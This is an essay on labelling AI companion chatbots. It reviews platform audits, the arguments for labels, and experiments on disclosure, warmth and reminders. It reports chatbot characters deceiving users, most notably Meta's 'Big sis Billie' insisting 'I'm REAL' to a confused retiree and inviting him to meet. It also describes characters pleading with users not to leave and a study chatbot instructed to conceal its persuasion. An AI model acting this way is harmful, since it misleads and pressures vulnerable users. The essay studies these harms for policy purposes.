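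Every step has to work for the label to appear. The generator may not write the record, and a screenshot or an editing app may remove it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, also told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it.

Provenance data can also produce labels that are accurate but misleading. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* reports that in 2024 Meta's systems applied the label "Made with AI" even to content with minor AI edits, which surprised many of its creators. Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which covers both generated and edited material and is therefore less likely to be wrong but also less informative.

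Where a file has no record, a platform can use software that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. Such detectors miss some AI accounts and wrongly flag some real people, and the second error can become the larger problem when AI accounts are rare. For example, if 10,000 of a platform's million profiles feature an AI-generated person, a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of real people would flag 9,000 AI profiles and 19,800 real ones. More than two-thirds of the flagged profiles would belong to real people. These figures are invented, but they show why an appeal process matters even with a good detector. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects the December rule to bring more such mistakes, and Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right".

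Detecting a chatbot is harder than detecting a generated face. A short message such as "haha same, how was the exam?" contains almost nothing to show whether a person or a language model wrote it, and ordinary text has no record of its origin. A platform can look at behaviour instead, such as whether an account replies within two seconds at any hour. But the owner can program delays and offline hours, and some human-run accounts have staff who answer around the clock. If a chatbot drafts the replies and a person sends them, it isn't obvious what the label should say.

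Platforms don't need to detect AI characters they run themselves, such as Meta's AI Studio characters or Corvin on Character.AI. The technical limits on detection matter only when an outsider connects a chatbot to an ordinary account without disclosing it.

### What Indicator's audits found

Platforms publish totals for their AI labels. Outlook Business' *Instagram's New AI Rule* (2026) repeats Meta's count that users saw the "AI info" label on more than 330 million pieces of Instagram content in 29 days of October 2024. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* counts a "view" whenever the label appears on a screen, whether or not anyone looks at it. The totals also leave out AI content that Meta failed to label, so they can't show what share of AI content it caught.

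In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator tested how often platforms label AI content by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta regularly missed even content from their own generators. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

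For the second audit, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved. Its rate was low partly because Meta's image generator did not seem to attach C2PA records, although Meta sits on the coalition's steering committee. Whether a platform labelled a file also depended on the device Indicator used to upload it.

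This test was close to the easiest the platforms could face, because the files came from well-known companies that have promised to mark their output. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, or remove the mark. Platforms therefore probably label deliberately disguised content at a lower rate than Indicator found. Both audits came before Instagram's December rule, which may raise labelling rates by pushing creators to declare their use of AI. But enforcing that rule depends on detection, and Instagram had the worst record of the five platforms.

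### Why these audits do not measure chat characters

Indicator's results are weak evidence of how often users of chat characters see a label. An audit of posts tests whether a platform recognised a file that somebody else made. A platform already knows that its own chatbot is AI, and it could label every character and still leave users confused. Big sis Billie's chat, for example, would have passed a test that checked only whether a notice existed.

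Conversely, Instagram could miss nearly every AI photograph that people upload and still put a clear banner on each AI Studio chat. The 14% is therefore not an estimate of how many Instagram chatbots have labels.

An audit of chat characters would have to follow conversations. Researchers could pick a few hundred characters on each service, including obscure ones, and record whether the label appears on the profile, in the inbox and at the start of the chat. They would check again after 50 messages, in a voice call and in lock-screen notifications. Then they would ask each character whether it is human, once plainly and once during a role-play, and note any answer that contradicts the label.

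Undisclosed chatbots on ordinary accounts need a separate test, because nobody has a list of them to sample from. Researchers could copy Indicator's method by creating such accounts and checking whether the platform detects them. To avoid deceiving strangers, they could let the accounts talk only to volunteers who know about the experiment. But an account with a dozen willing contacts behaves differently from one that messages thousands of people, so a platform that misses the test accounts might still detect the larger ones.

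## Why label AI characters, and what are the objections?

The usual case for labels is that people should know when they are talking to a machine. Many lawmakers agree. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists disclosure among the common themes of the companion-chatbot laws that twelve American states have passed. But the case for labels combines four arguments, each of which depends on a moral premise about what people owe one another and an empirical premise about what labels do.

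| Argument | Moral premise | Empirical premise |
|---|---|---|
| Right to know | People are entitled to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine | Some people can't tell, and a label would inform them |
| Better judgement | Users and parents should be able to decide for themselves how far to trust a character | People who know a character is an AI judge its advice and affection better |
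| Protection | Operators owe extra care to people who are easily misled | Children and impaired adults are less able to recognise an AI, but can understand a label |
| Enforcement | AI accounts should follow rules that platforms and governments can enforce | Labels make those accounts easier to filter, audit and act against |

No experiment can settle the moral premises, and someone who accepts all four could still oppose a badge that nobody reads.

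### The right to know

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a well-known version of this argument in 2023. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him calling AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people", which he thought would do enormous damage to trust. He wanted the law to ban both making them and passing them on. A post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions concludes that his argument is more complicated than an analogy with forged money. Still, the analogy helps explain how these systems could harm even people they never fool, since a boy who knows that some friendly strangers online are software has a reason to doubt the real ones.

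Dennett's argument depends on the consequences of deception, but deception may be wrong even when it does no harm. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), a paper on the ethics of using bots in research, argues that deception deliberately bypasses a person's autonomy. On this view, an operator wrongs a woman if it gives her a software penfriend without telling her it is software, even if the letters make her happy.

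The obvious objection to labelling is that most users of companion apps already know they are talking to a bot. This was apparently true of ELLEgirlBuddy, one of the earliest companions for teenagers, which posed as a teenage girl on instant-messaging services to draw girls to a magazine's website. Lamo and Calo (2019) report in *Regulating Bot Speech* that few people mistook it for a person, though many talked to it at length. The site could then study the transcripts to learn about the girls its advertisers wanted to reach. An "I am a bot" label would not have told the girls who was reading their messages.

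The argument for labelling still holds, because the right to know protects anyone who has not realised they are talking to a bot, and a small label is little trouble for everyone else. But the objection does suggest that labels matter more in some places than in others. The European Union's draft AI Act of 2021 did not require notice where the context made it obvious that someone was dealing with a bot, as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) explains. That exception makes sense for a talking dragon but is riskier for a character with a human face, because what is obvious to most adults may not be obvious to a 10-year-old.

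Some creators also have good reasons for using an artificial face. A woman with a stalker may want to post videos without showing her own. She doesn't need an exemption from labelling, because a label can disclose that her face is artificial without giving her name. Researchers sometimes need invented identities too. Lamo and Calo describe a study in which the political scientist Kevin Munger ran Twitter bots that posed as black or white men and rebuked users for racist abuse. The rebukes worked best when they came from apparently white men with many followers, which Munger could hardly have discovered with a label on each profile. Supervised research may therefore need an exemption.

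### Judging advice and affection

Suppose Dr Corvin, the invented psychologist, advises a girl to keep her panic attacks to herself. If she knows from a label that no psychologist wrote this, she has a reason to check it with someone else. The label also helps her father if he sees an unfamiliar name in her inbox, because he will want to ask different questions about a chatbot than about a boy from another school. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) favours this sort of approach, with transparency, targeted safeguards and help for parents instead of age verification and blanket bans.

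However, the words "this is an AI" leave out much of what the girl needs to know. Claypool (2023), in *Chatbots Are Not People*, a report for the American consumer group Public Citizen, argues that even a clearly labelled system can lead users to believe there is a sentient mind behind it. Such a label also leaves out the character's instructions, though a notice could include them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice that told people the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a basic AI notice made no significant difference to how people perceived a flattering chatbot.

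A label can also give an operator an excuse. In *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (Hendrix, 2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford University argues that relying on disclosure and consent shifts responsibility to users. For example, an operator could build a jealous boyfriend character that begs a 14-year-old not to log off, put an AI label above the chat, and tell her parents that she knew it was an AI.

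This is a good reason not to accept a label as a defence, but it doesn't justify doing without labels. Medicines come with leaflets, and manufacturers still have to make them safe. A more practical worry is that lawmakers will pass an easy labelling rule and neglect harder measures. There is little sign of this in the twelve states, whose laws, according to Tobey and colleagues, also commonly cover crisis protocols, safeguards for minors and false claims about professional services.

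### Children and impaired adults

Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society, another of Hendrix's contributors, argues for labelling to protect people who struggle to judge what is real. These include children, who take years to learn to do so, and some people with severe mental illness or cognitive impairment. Profile pictures, check marks and "available" statuses add to the difficulty by making a chat with software look like a chat with a friend. Garofalo thinks an opening disclaimer is not enough and wants frequent, firm reminders.

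One objection to labels is that people stop noticing messages they see all the time, which *The Transparency Trap* (2026) calls warning fatigue. The paper points out that a warning works only if people notice it, understand it and think it matters to what they are doing. A 12-year-old who has seen the same label 400 times may stop noticing it, and a man with dementia may notice it but not know what "AI" means. Labels could therefore be least effective for the people who most need protection. The paper adds that users may take a disclaimer such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, which could make them trust the chatbot more.

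Better timing and wording might help. An operator could show a notice when a user asks whether a character is real or starts planning to visit it, and could write "No person is reading your messages" instead of "AI-generated". A parent or carer may also understand a label that the user doesn't. None of this helps someone who is alone with the phone and can't understand the notice. Protecting that person would require changing what the character is allowed to write.

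### Finding and filtering AI accounts

If every AI account carried a label that software could recognise, a parent could block all such accounts from a child's inbox, and researchers could draw a random sample of them to test. A platform could remove an account for hiding its label without proving that it had hurt anyone. Dennett suggested something similar, which he compared to the pattern that helps machines recognise banknotes. He wanted phones and computers to detect fake people and interrupt with a warning.

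One objection to labelling is that accounts without a label may start to look more human. Researchers call this the implied truth effect and have found it with warnings on disputed content. When only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. These studies tested posts and pictures, so they don't show how much people would trust an unlabelled profile that messages them.

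Labelling some AI characters would make it reasonable to trust unlabelled accounts somewhat more. If 100 of 1,000 accounts are AI characters and none are labelled, a stranger's account has a 10% chance of being one. If the platform labels 60 of them, 40 remain among the 940 unlabelled accounts, and the chance that an unlabelled account is an AI character falls to about 4%. But a user who assumes that all unlabelled accounts are human is worse off than before. The 40 unlabelled AI characters are also likely to include the ones whose owners tried hardest to hide them.

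Enforcing bot-labelling rules can also harm real people. Lamo and Calo imagine a local politician who reports a persistent critic on Twitter as an undisclosed bot. If the critic is a person, they may have to give up their anonymity to prove it. In *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, the Knight First Amendment Institute warns that careless labelling rules could also silence less powerful communities and lead platforms to remove lawful posts by humans.

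The draft EU Act partly avoided this problem by placing the duty on the company that provides the bot, so regulators wouldn't need to identify whoever was using it. This works for characters that Meta or Character.AI run themselves, but not for undisclosed chatbots on ordinary accounts. Lamo and Calo advise lawmakers to regulate one kind of bot at a time and name the harm that justifies each rule. A rule for companion chatbots that message minors would fit that advice better than one for every automated account.

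### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef from New Jersey, died after setting out to meet Meta's character "Big sis Billie". His case is a hard test for labels because Meta had provided some. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), the Reuters account of his death, draws on the full transcript, which is only about a thousand words long.

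Wongbandue had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, and his wife had booked him a dementia screening. Nobody knows how he came across Billie on Facebook Messenger. His first message was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the character began to flirt.

He had three signs of what Billie was, and they didn't agree:

- The opening notice began "Messages are generated by AI", but soon scrolled out of view.
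- The letters "AI" appeared under Billie's name throughout, in smaller type.
- A blue check mark appeared beside the profile picture throughout. Meta uses it to show that a profile is authentic.

Billie then contradicted the two AI labels. Wongbandue asked several times whether she was real, and the character replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It suggested meeting in person and gave him an address in New York with a door code. On the evening of 25 March, he fell while hurrying in the dark to catch a train and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

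The objection that users already know doesn't apply to him. He suspected that something was wrong, asked about it and got a false answer, which violates the right to know more directly than a missing label would. His daughter Julie thinks he would probably not have believed that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real, though no one can be sure, given how confused he was. His family tried hard to keep him at home, but they thought he was going to be robbed and didn't know he was talking to a chatbot, so nobody had told him the fact most likely to change his mind. When Julie opened the chat the next day, she recognised at once that it was an AI, but the same screen had not made that clear to her father.

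The labels could not respond to him, but the character kept writing, answered his questions and told him it had feelings for him. A person with sound judgement who is enjoying a romance can read "I'm real" as part of the story, just as a theatre audience knows that the actor playing Hamlet isn't a prince. A person who sincerely wants to know has to decide whether to believe two small letters or a character that seems to love them. That person can't rely on the label unless the character also tells the truth.

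Meta's internal standards at the time did not restrict characters from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet. Horwitz reports that four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie and other Meta characters were still doing both with a Reuters journalist. Mahari doubts that a one-line disclaimer can be enough, partly because it is hard to ensure that a chatbot never contradicts it. An operator can at least forbid a character from claiming to be real when a user keeps asking whether it is, or is arranging to travel to meet it, since that user almost certainly wants the truth.

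### An unmarked profile and a chosen dragon

A 15-year-old might get a message on a social platform from "Jess, 16", who has ordinary holiday photos and likes the same band. Jess is a chatbot, but nothing on the profile discloses this. Another 15-year-old might open a role-play app, browse the fantasy characters and pick a dragon that guards a library.

All four arguments apply to Jess. The teenager didn't ask for an AI friend, can't easily tell that Jess is an AI, and might end the conversation if they found out. Cases like this may become more common. Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI, who also wrote for Hendrix's collection, notes that young people once had to seek out an app such as Replika to find an AI companion, but Meta and X now build companions into platforms teenagers already use.

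A label adds almost nothing for the teenager role-playing with a dragon, and repeating it during the story might spoil the game. The easy solution is to keep the notice outside the story, on a banner or a profile, much as the word "novel" goes on a book's cover and not on every page. That doesn't help artists whose work depends on leaving people unsure whether a bot or a human is writing, and Lamo and Calo worry that compulsory labels would destroy such work. But artists can make such work without sending private messages to teenagers.

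*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies on the ethics of human-like chatbots and found no general verdict for or against them. Whether a design was acceptable depended on disclosure, the setting, and whether users knowingly take part in make-believe. By that standard, the dragon is acceptable but Jess is not. Cases in between are harder to judge. A 6-year-old can choose a dragon and believe it is alive. A lonely adult can pick a girlfriend from a menu, knowing she is a chatbot, and find after six months that knowing this no longer makes much difference.

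Even a teenager who chose a dragon character may feel too guilty to log off if it tells her that it will cry all night when she leaves.

### Should chatbots speak as though they had feelings?

Some critics think changing how chatbots speak would be a better remedy than labelling them. Luria (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design*, argues that disclosure can't solve the problem because most people already know they aren't talking to a human, and human-like language encourages them to feel a connection anyway. She would remove cues such as a well-timed "hmm", a pause as if in thought and a claim to enjoy talking to the user. She suggests that a companion could still offer support without writing "I also feel that way sometimes." Claypool agrees that companies choose this human-like manner and could train their systems to show less of it.

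The case for labelling is moral as well as practical. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* argues that a bot that tells someone it loves them is lying, because it has no such feeling. This seems right for Billie, but it is less convincing for a character in a romance that the user is helping to write, since an actor who declares love on stage isn't lying to anyone. The argument holds when the operator leads the user to believe that the feeling is real.

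New York has enacted a strong version of the proposal for minors. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts replies suggesting that a companion is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions". A library dragon that admits to being afraid of knights would seem to break this rule, even if the teenager chose it and knows it is fictional. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*, the original bill went further and covered any suggestion that the chatbot was a real or fictional character.

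Ordinary kindness is also hard to separate from simulated feeling. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. If a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that," the reply could count as encouragement or as forbidden flattery. A flat "Information received" would avoid the problem, but a child who has just admitted to being bullied might not confide in anyone again.

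The case for preserving role-play is that characters' feelings are much of what makes it worthwhile. A story about a dragon with no fears or desires would be dull. The teenagers on Reddit who rehearsed difficult conversations in invented scenes would have gained little from a partner who showed no reaction. Some studies reviewed by Ferrario and colleagues also argue that human-like cues can make people more open to care, although the review treats these benefits more cautiously than the risks. Luria's claim that chatbots could become less human-like without losing much is plausible for a homework helper, but much less so for a game whose purpose is talking to a character.

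A middle position would let characters have feelings inside the story but not make users responsible for them. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend a coherent, emotionally nuanced personality that doesn't mislead users about consciousness or needs, and that never shows jealousy or distress when users leave. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) advises against displays of fear or suffering that make users want to protect the companion, unless these serve a clear purpose that outweighs the harm. A dragon character could then be terrified of a knight in the story, but would wish a teenager good night when she writes that she has to go to bed.

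This position seems better than either extreme, because it targets the replies that put pressure on users and leaves most fiction alone. It would be hardest to apply to love stories. When a girl types "I have to leave you" to Corvin, she may be ending a chapter or trying to close the app, and he can plead with her to stay only in the first case.

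## Do labels and reminders change how people respond?

Noticing a label, knowing that a character is an AI, being influenced by it and becoming attached to it are four separate outcomes, and a label that changes one may not change the others. Suppose Corvin's operator puts an "AI" badge under his name. The girl who talks to him may never notice it, or she may have known for months that he is software. Even if she knows, she may still follow his advice about her friends, or ignore the advice but miss him when the app is down.

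Experiments suggest that labelling a chatbot as an AI does little to weaken its influence on adults who already know they are talking to a chatbot. People who would otherwise take the chatbot for a person feel somewhat less close to it when they learn that it is an AI. There is much less evidence about minors or about attachment over weeks, and researchers don't appear to have tested periodic reminders directly.

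### An identity label on a persuasive chatbot

The most informative test of an identity label concerned politics. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) recruited 1,500 British adults in the week before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to require that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot. Each participant rated a policy, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

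The chatbot was identical for everyone, and only the notices differed. Some participants saw none. Others had to spend at least ten seconds on a card saying that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person", and a banner with the same message stayed above and below the chat. The rest saw a longer card with an added intent disclosure, which quoted the chatbot's instructions to change their opinion and to conceal this.

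| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 points |
| Identity label | 494 | 13.1 points |
| Identity label and intent disclosure | 497 | 6.3 points |

The identity label made practically no difference. A small study can miss a real difference, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also ran an equivalence test. They decided in advance to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as negligible, and their data ruled out a larger effect in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it.

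People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw only the identity label remembered it afterwards. But it told them little new, because 98% or 99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly three in ten of those who saw no label falsely remembered one. The experiment therefore shows how a label affects people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Only about five to ten people in the unlabelled group didn't know, far too few to show how a label would have affected them. The researchers' conclusions also exclude labels on social media posts, because people may have no other way of knowing whether AI made a post.

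They do cite one study, by Boissin and colleagues, that varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human. The AI was about equally persuasive either way. So someone who learns from a label that a persuasive stranger is a chatbot may still be persuaded nearly as much.

Disclosing the chatbot's intent roughly halved the shift. Participants who saw this notice looked harder for counterarguments, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale, though they weren't significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so leaving early doesn't explain the smaller shift.

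Applying this result to companions takes some guesswork, because the experiment covered one short political chat and didn't measure attachment. If Corvin's operator had instructed him to discourage users from logging off, telling the girl about that instruction might well change how she reacts when he pleads with her to stay. Some adults in Yun and colleagues' month-long study were disenchanted when they saw their chatbot's instructions.

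But an operator can disclose only the instructions it has given. A model may learn from people's ratings to flatter them without being instructed to, so Corvin's full instructions could leave out one of the main reasons he is hard to resist. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that people may get used to an intent disclosure, and that an operator could write a misleading one. They want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

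### When people would otherwise think it was a person

A label would give new information to a teenager who gets a message from a chatbot called "Jess, 16" and thinks she is a real girl. To study cases like this, researchers have to deceive some participants. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 334 German university students answered eight personal questions and read a partner's answers to the same questions. The researchers had prepared the partners' answers in advance, some written by real students and some by a language model playing fictional students. They told about half the participants that their partner was an AI and the rest that it was a human, regardless of which was true.

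Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with more overlap meaning more closeness. Closeness averaged 3.72 among those who thought their partner was an AI and 4.17 among those who thought it was human. The gap is about a quarter of the ordinary spread in people's scores.

Participants still grew closer to a partner they believed was an AI. Over the eight questions, closeness rose by about 1.0 point with the AI label and 1.2 with the human one. Subtracting these rises from the final scores suggests that more than half the gap existed before the personal questions began. The AI label apparently lowered people's expectations more than it slowed the bonding. A few weeks of conversation might close the gap, although an experiment with a single conversation can't show that.

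Studies of emotional support have found a similar penalty. Keung and So (2025), in *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, had 110 adults in Hong Kong talk to the same counselling chatbot. Those who thought it was a human counsellor rated its support at 7.12 on average, and those who knew it was an AI rated it at 6.34. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which an AI wrote every reply and researchers labelled the replies at random. People found the replies labelled as human more empathetic.

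However, people benefited from a 25-minute conversation about their feelings whether they believed they were talking to an AI or a person, according to earlier research cited in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

These experiments can't show how many teenagers would stop replying to Jess once they saw a label, because the participants had agreed to finish a conversation. They were also all adults, and both research teams excluded people with psychiatric conditions, so the results are weak evidence about the users who cause the most concern.

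### What 11- to 15-year-olds thought of a franker chatbot

The best evidence on minors comes from *I am here for you*, in which Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) asked 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents to read two conversations. In both, a student tells a chatbot that their group ignored their ideas for a school project, and the chatbot encourages them to raise the problem with the group. One chatbot has a relational style and writes, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other, in what the researchers call a transparent style, mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, avoids "I", and refers to what many students go through.

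| Adolescents' average rating, from 1 to 5 | Relational | Transparent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeable | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

Of the 253 adolescents who chose a style or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one, and 19% had no preference. Another 27 adolescents didn't want to talk to either. Of the parents, who answered for their child, 29% chose the transparent chatbot and more than half chose the relational one.

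The average ratings in Kim and colleagues' study don't really support their conclusion that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would mean that a chatbot could be franker without seeming less helpful. The gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, and the researchers count the gap in trust as a real difference. They base their conclusion about helpfulness on a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender and gave a p-value of 0.082, just short of the usual threshold for significance (0.05).

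Such an adjustment shouldn't normally remove the gap, because each adolescent rated both chatbots and was the same age both times. One possible explanation is that the model estimated the gap at age zero, which can happen if researchers enter age without first subtracting the average. With this many adolescents and this much spread in their answers, a simple comparison of the two averages would be clearly significant.

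A non-significant result also doesn't show that two things are equal, and the researchers ran no equivalence test like the one in the political experiment. The adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful, but they rated both well above the middle of the scale. A franker style may therefore make a chatbot seem less helpful, though apparently not by much.

Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot also reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents described poorer family relationships. On an anxiety scale where the average young person scores 50, those who preferred the relational style averaged 51.3, so they were about as anxious as young people generally. The few who preferred the transparent style, about 35 adolescents, averaged 44.9, so they were less anxious than average. Depressive symptoms didn't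 differ significantly between the groups. The finding is a reason to watch how distressed teenagers respond to warm chatbots, but it doesn't show that most teenagers who like them are distressed.

The chatbots also differed in much more than disclosure, so it is unclear what the adolescents were reacting to. The transparent one was cooler, offered less praise and never promised to be there. The researchers acknowledge that tone and disclosure are hard to separate. Another version could combine disclosure with a warm tone, for example: "That sounds horrible. I'm an AI, so I can't feel it with you, but your ideas deserved a hearing." Namvarpour and colleagues recommend this mixture of warmth and honesty for teenagers' chatbots, but they haven't tested it. Participants also read transcripts rather than chatting with the chatbots themselves, so the adolescents could judge which one they liked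 but couldn't become attached to it.

In *Transparent robots*, van Straten, Peter and Kühne (2023) studied 276 children aged 8 to 10 in live conversation with a robot. For some of the children, the robot explained that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Hearing this reduced their trust in the robot and their closeness to it, partly because they saw it as less human. The children could presumably see that it was a robot, so they probably learned more from hearing what it couldn't think or feel than from hearing that it was a machine. If the same is true of chatbots, "Corvin can't miss you" may have more effect than "Corvin is an AI". But the result may not carry over, because a robot in the room is very different from a character on a teenager's phone.

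### Could reminders do harm?

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, think that reminding people a chatbot isn't human may not help and could even do harm. Their February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* criticised laws, such as those of New York and California, that require repeated reminders. They explain their reasoning in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* and in an interview by Higley (2026), *Ask the expert*. Some steps in their argument rest on research, and others are predictions.

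| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| People attached to chatbots already know they aren't human | Several studies of users |
| People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge or tease them | Research on why users confide |
| Confiding in someone strengthens attachment | Decades of research on relationships |
| Reminders could therefore lead users to confide more and become more attached | Prediction |
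| Some users are sad that their companion isn't human | Recent research on users' feelings |
| Reminders could deepen that sadness, especially in isolated people | Prediction |
| Reminders could lead a vulnerable user to consider suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot | Prediction, drawing on individual deaths |

The first step is well supported, and it is a good reason to doubt that repeating a known fact will prevent attachment. Laestadius limits this criticism to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, so it doesn't apply to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who kept asking whether Big sis Billie was real.

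The prediction that reminders make people confide more is much weaker. If a user already knows that Corvin is software, it isn't obvious why she would tell him more after reading it again, unless the reminder brings his discretion to mind at the right moment. The limited experimental evidence suggests the opposite. Kleinert and colleagues found that people wrote shorter answers when they believed their partner was an AI. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. They disclosed more to Sam, although most suspected that both were chatbots. In both experiments, however, people had just met their partners, and a user who has confided in the same character for a year may react differently.

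The prediction about distress is more plausible. A girl who has just told Corvin that nobody at school likes her could easily take "Corvin is not a person" to mean that she has no one. The same words would probably bother her less halfway through a story about a shipwreck. The researchers also expect reminders to do less harm in less emotional conversations.

The concern about suicide rests on a few deaths. One young person's final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot in its reality. Campos-Castillo also mentions two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She told Higley that it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or outside stress and mental health problems drove both. These cases don't show that a reminder caused the wish, but they do justify careful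 wording, and perhaps holding back a routine reminder when a user is in crisis and needs help from a person.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would keep reminders, but they want researchers to find out when operators should send or pause them and how to word them.

### What a month of conversation can show

A longer trial suggests that a chatbot's tone affects attachment even when people know they are talking to an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of their own. The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, an adjustable change to the model's internal calculations. Participants chatted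 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, and better understood, by about 10 points. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the novelty wore off and the gap was only 4 points by the twentieth. Warmth made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health over the month.

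About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues treat this pattern as an early sign of dependence, but it isn't a diagnosis. They would expect one extra person to develop it for every 23 people given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one.

Making a chatbot as cold as possible isn't an obvious solution. Attachment was highest with the moderately warm versions and lower with the warmest, perhaps because people found so much emotion in a machine off-putting. Among participants who chose to say goodbye at the end, 15.8% of those using the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Operators might do better to remove particular chatbot habits, such as claiming to need the user, than to make every reply formal.

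The trial also shows why a single session can mislead. In a second experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people talked to the chatbot only once. Its warmth had no detectable effect on their interest in AI companionship a month later, whereas a month of regular use did. Reminders could also have effects that appear only with repetition, or early effects that disappear once people stop reading them.

The existing long trials didn't vary reminders. Guingrich and Graziano compared Replika with word games, and Fang and colleagues varied voice and topic. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned minors to different reminders, break prompts or wordings and followed them for weeks. Lawmakers have therefore required reminders without direct evidence of whether they reduce dependence or, as critics argue, increase it.

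### The trial that is needed

Researchers could run such a trial with teenagers who already use a companion chatbot, with the consent of both the teenagers and their parents. The app would randomly give each teenager one of five versions for about three months:

| Version | What the teenager sees | What comparing it with the fixed label would show |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed label | A small "AI" label throughout | – |
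| Identity reminder | "Corvin is an AI, not a person", every half hour | Whether repeating a known fact has any effect |
| Feelings reminder | "Corvin can't miss you when you leave", every half hour | Whether information about feelings has an effect |
| Break prompt | A suggestion to take a break, every half hour, with no mention of AI | Whether interruption alone has an effect |
| Changed character | A Corvin who stays warm but never pleads or claims to need the user | Whether changing the character works better than adding a notice |

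The break prompt matters because any reminder also interrupts the chat. If teenagers who got identity reminders spent less time with Corvin, the interruption might be the cause, and a suggestion to go to bed might work just as well. The interval also matters because New York's law allows up to three hours between reminders, much longer than a 40-minute chat before bed.

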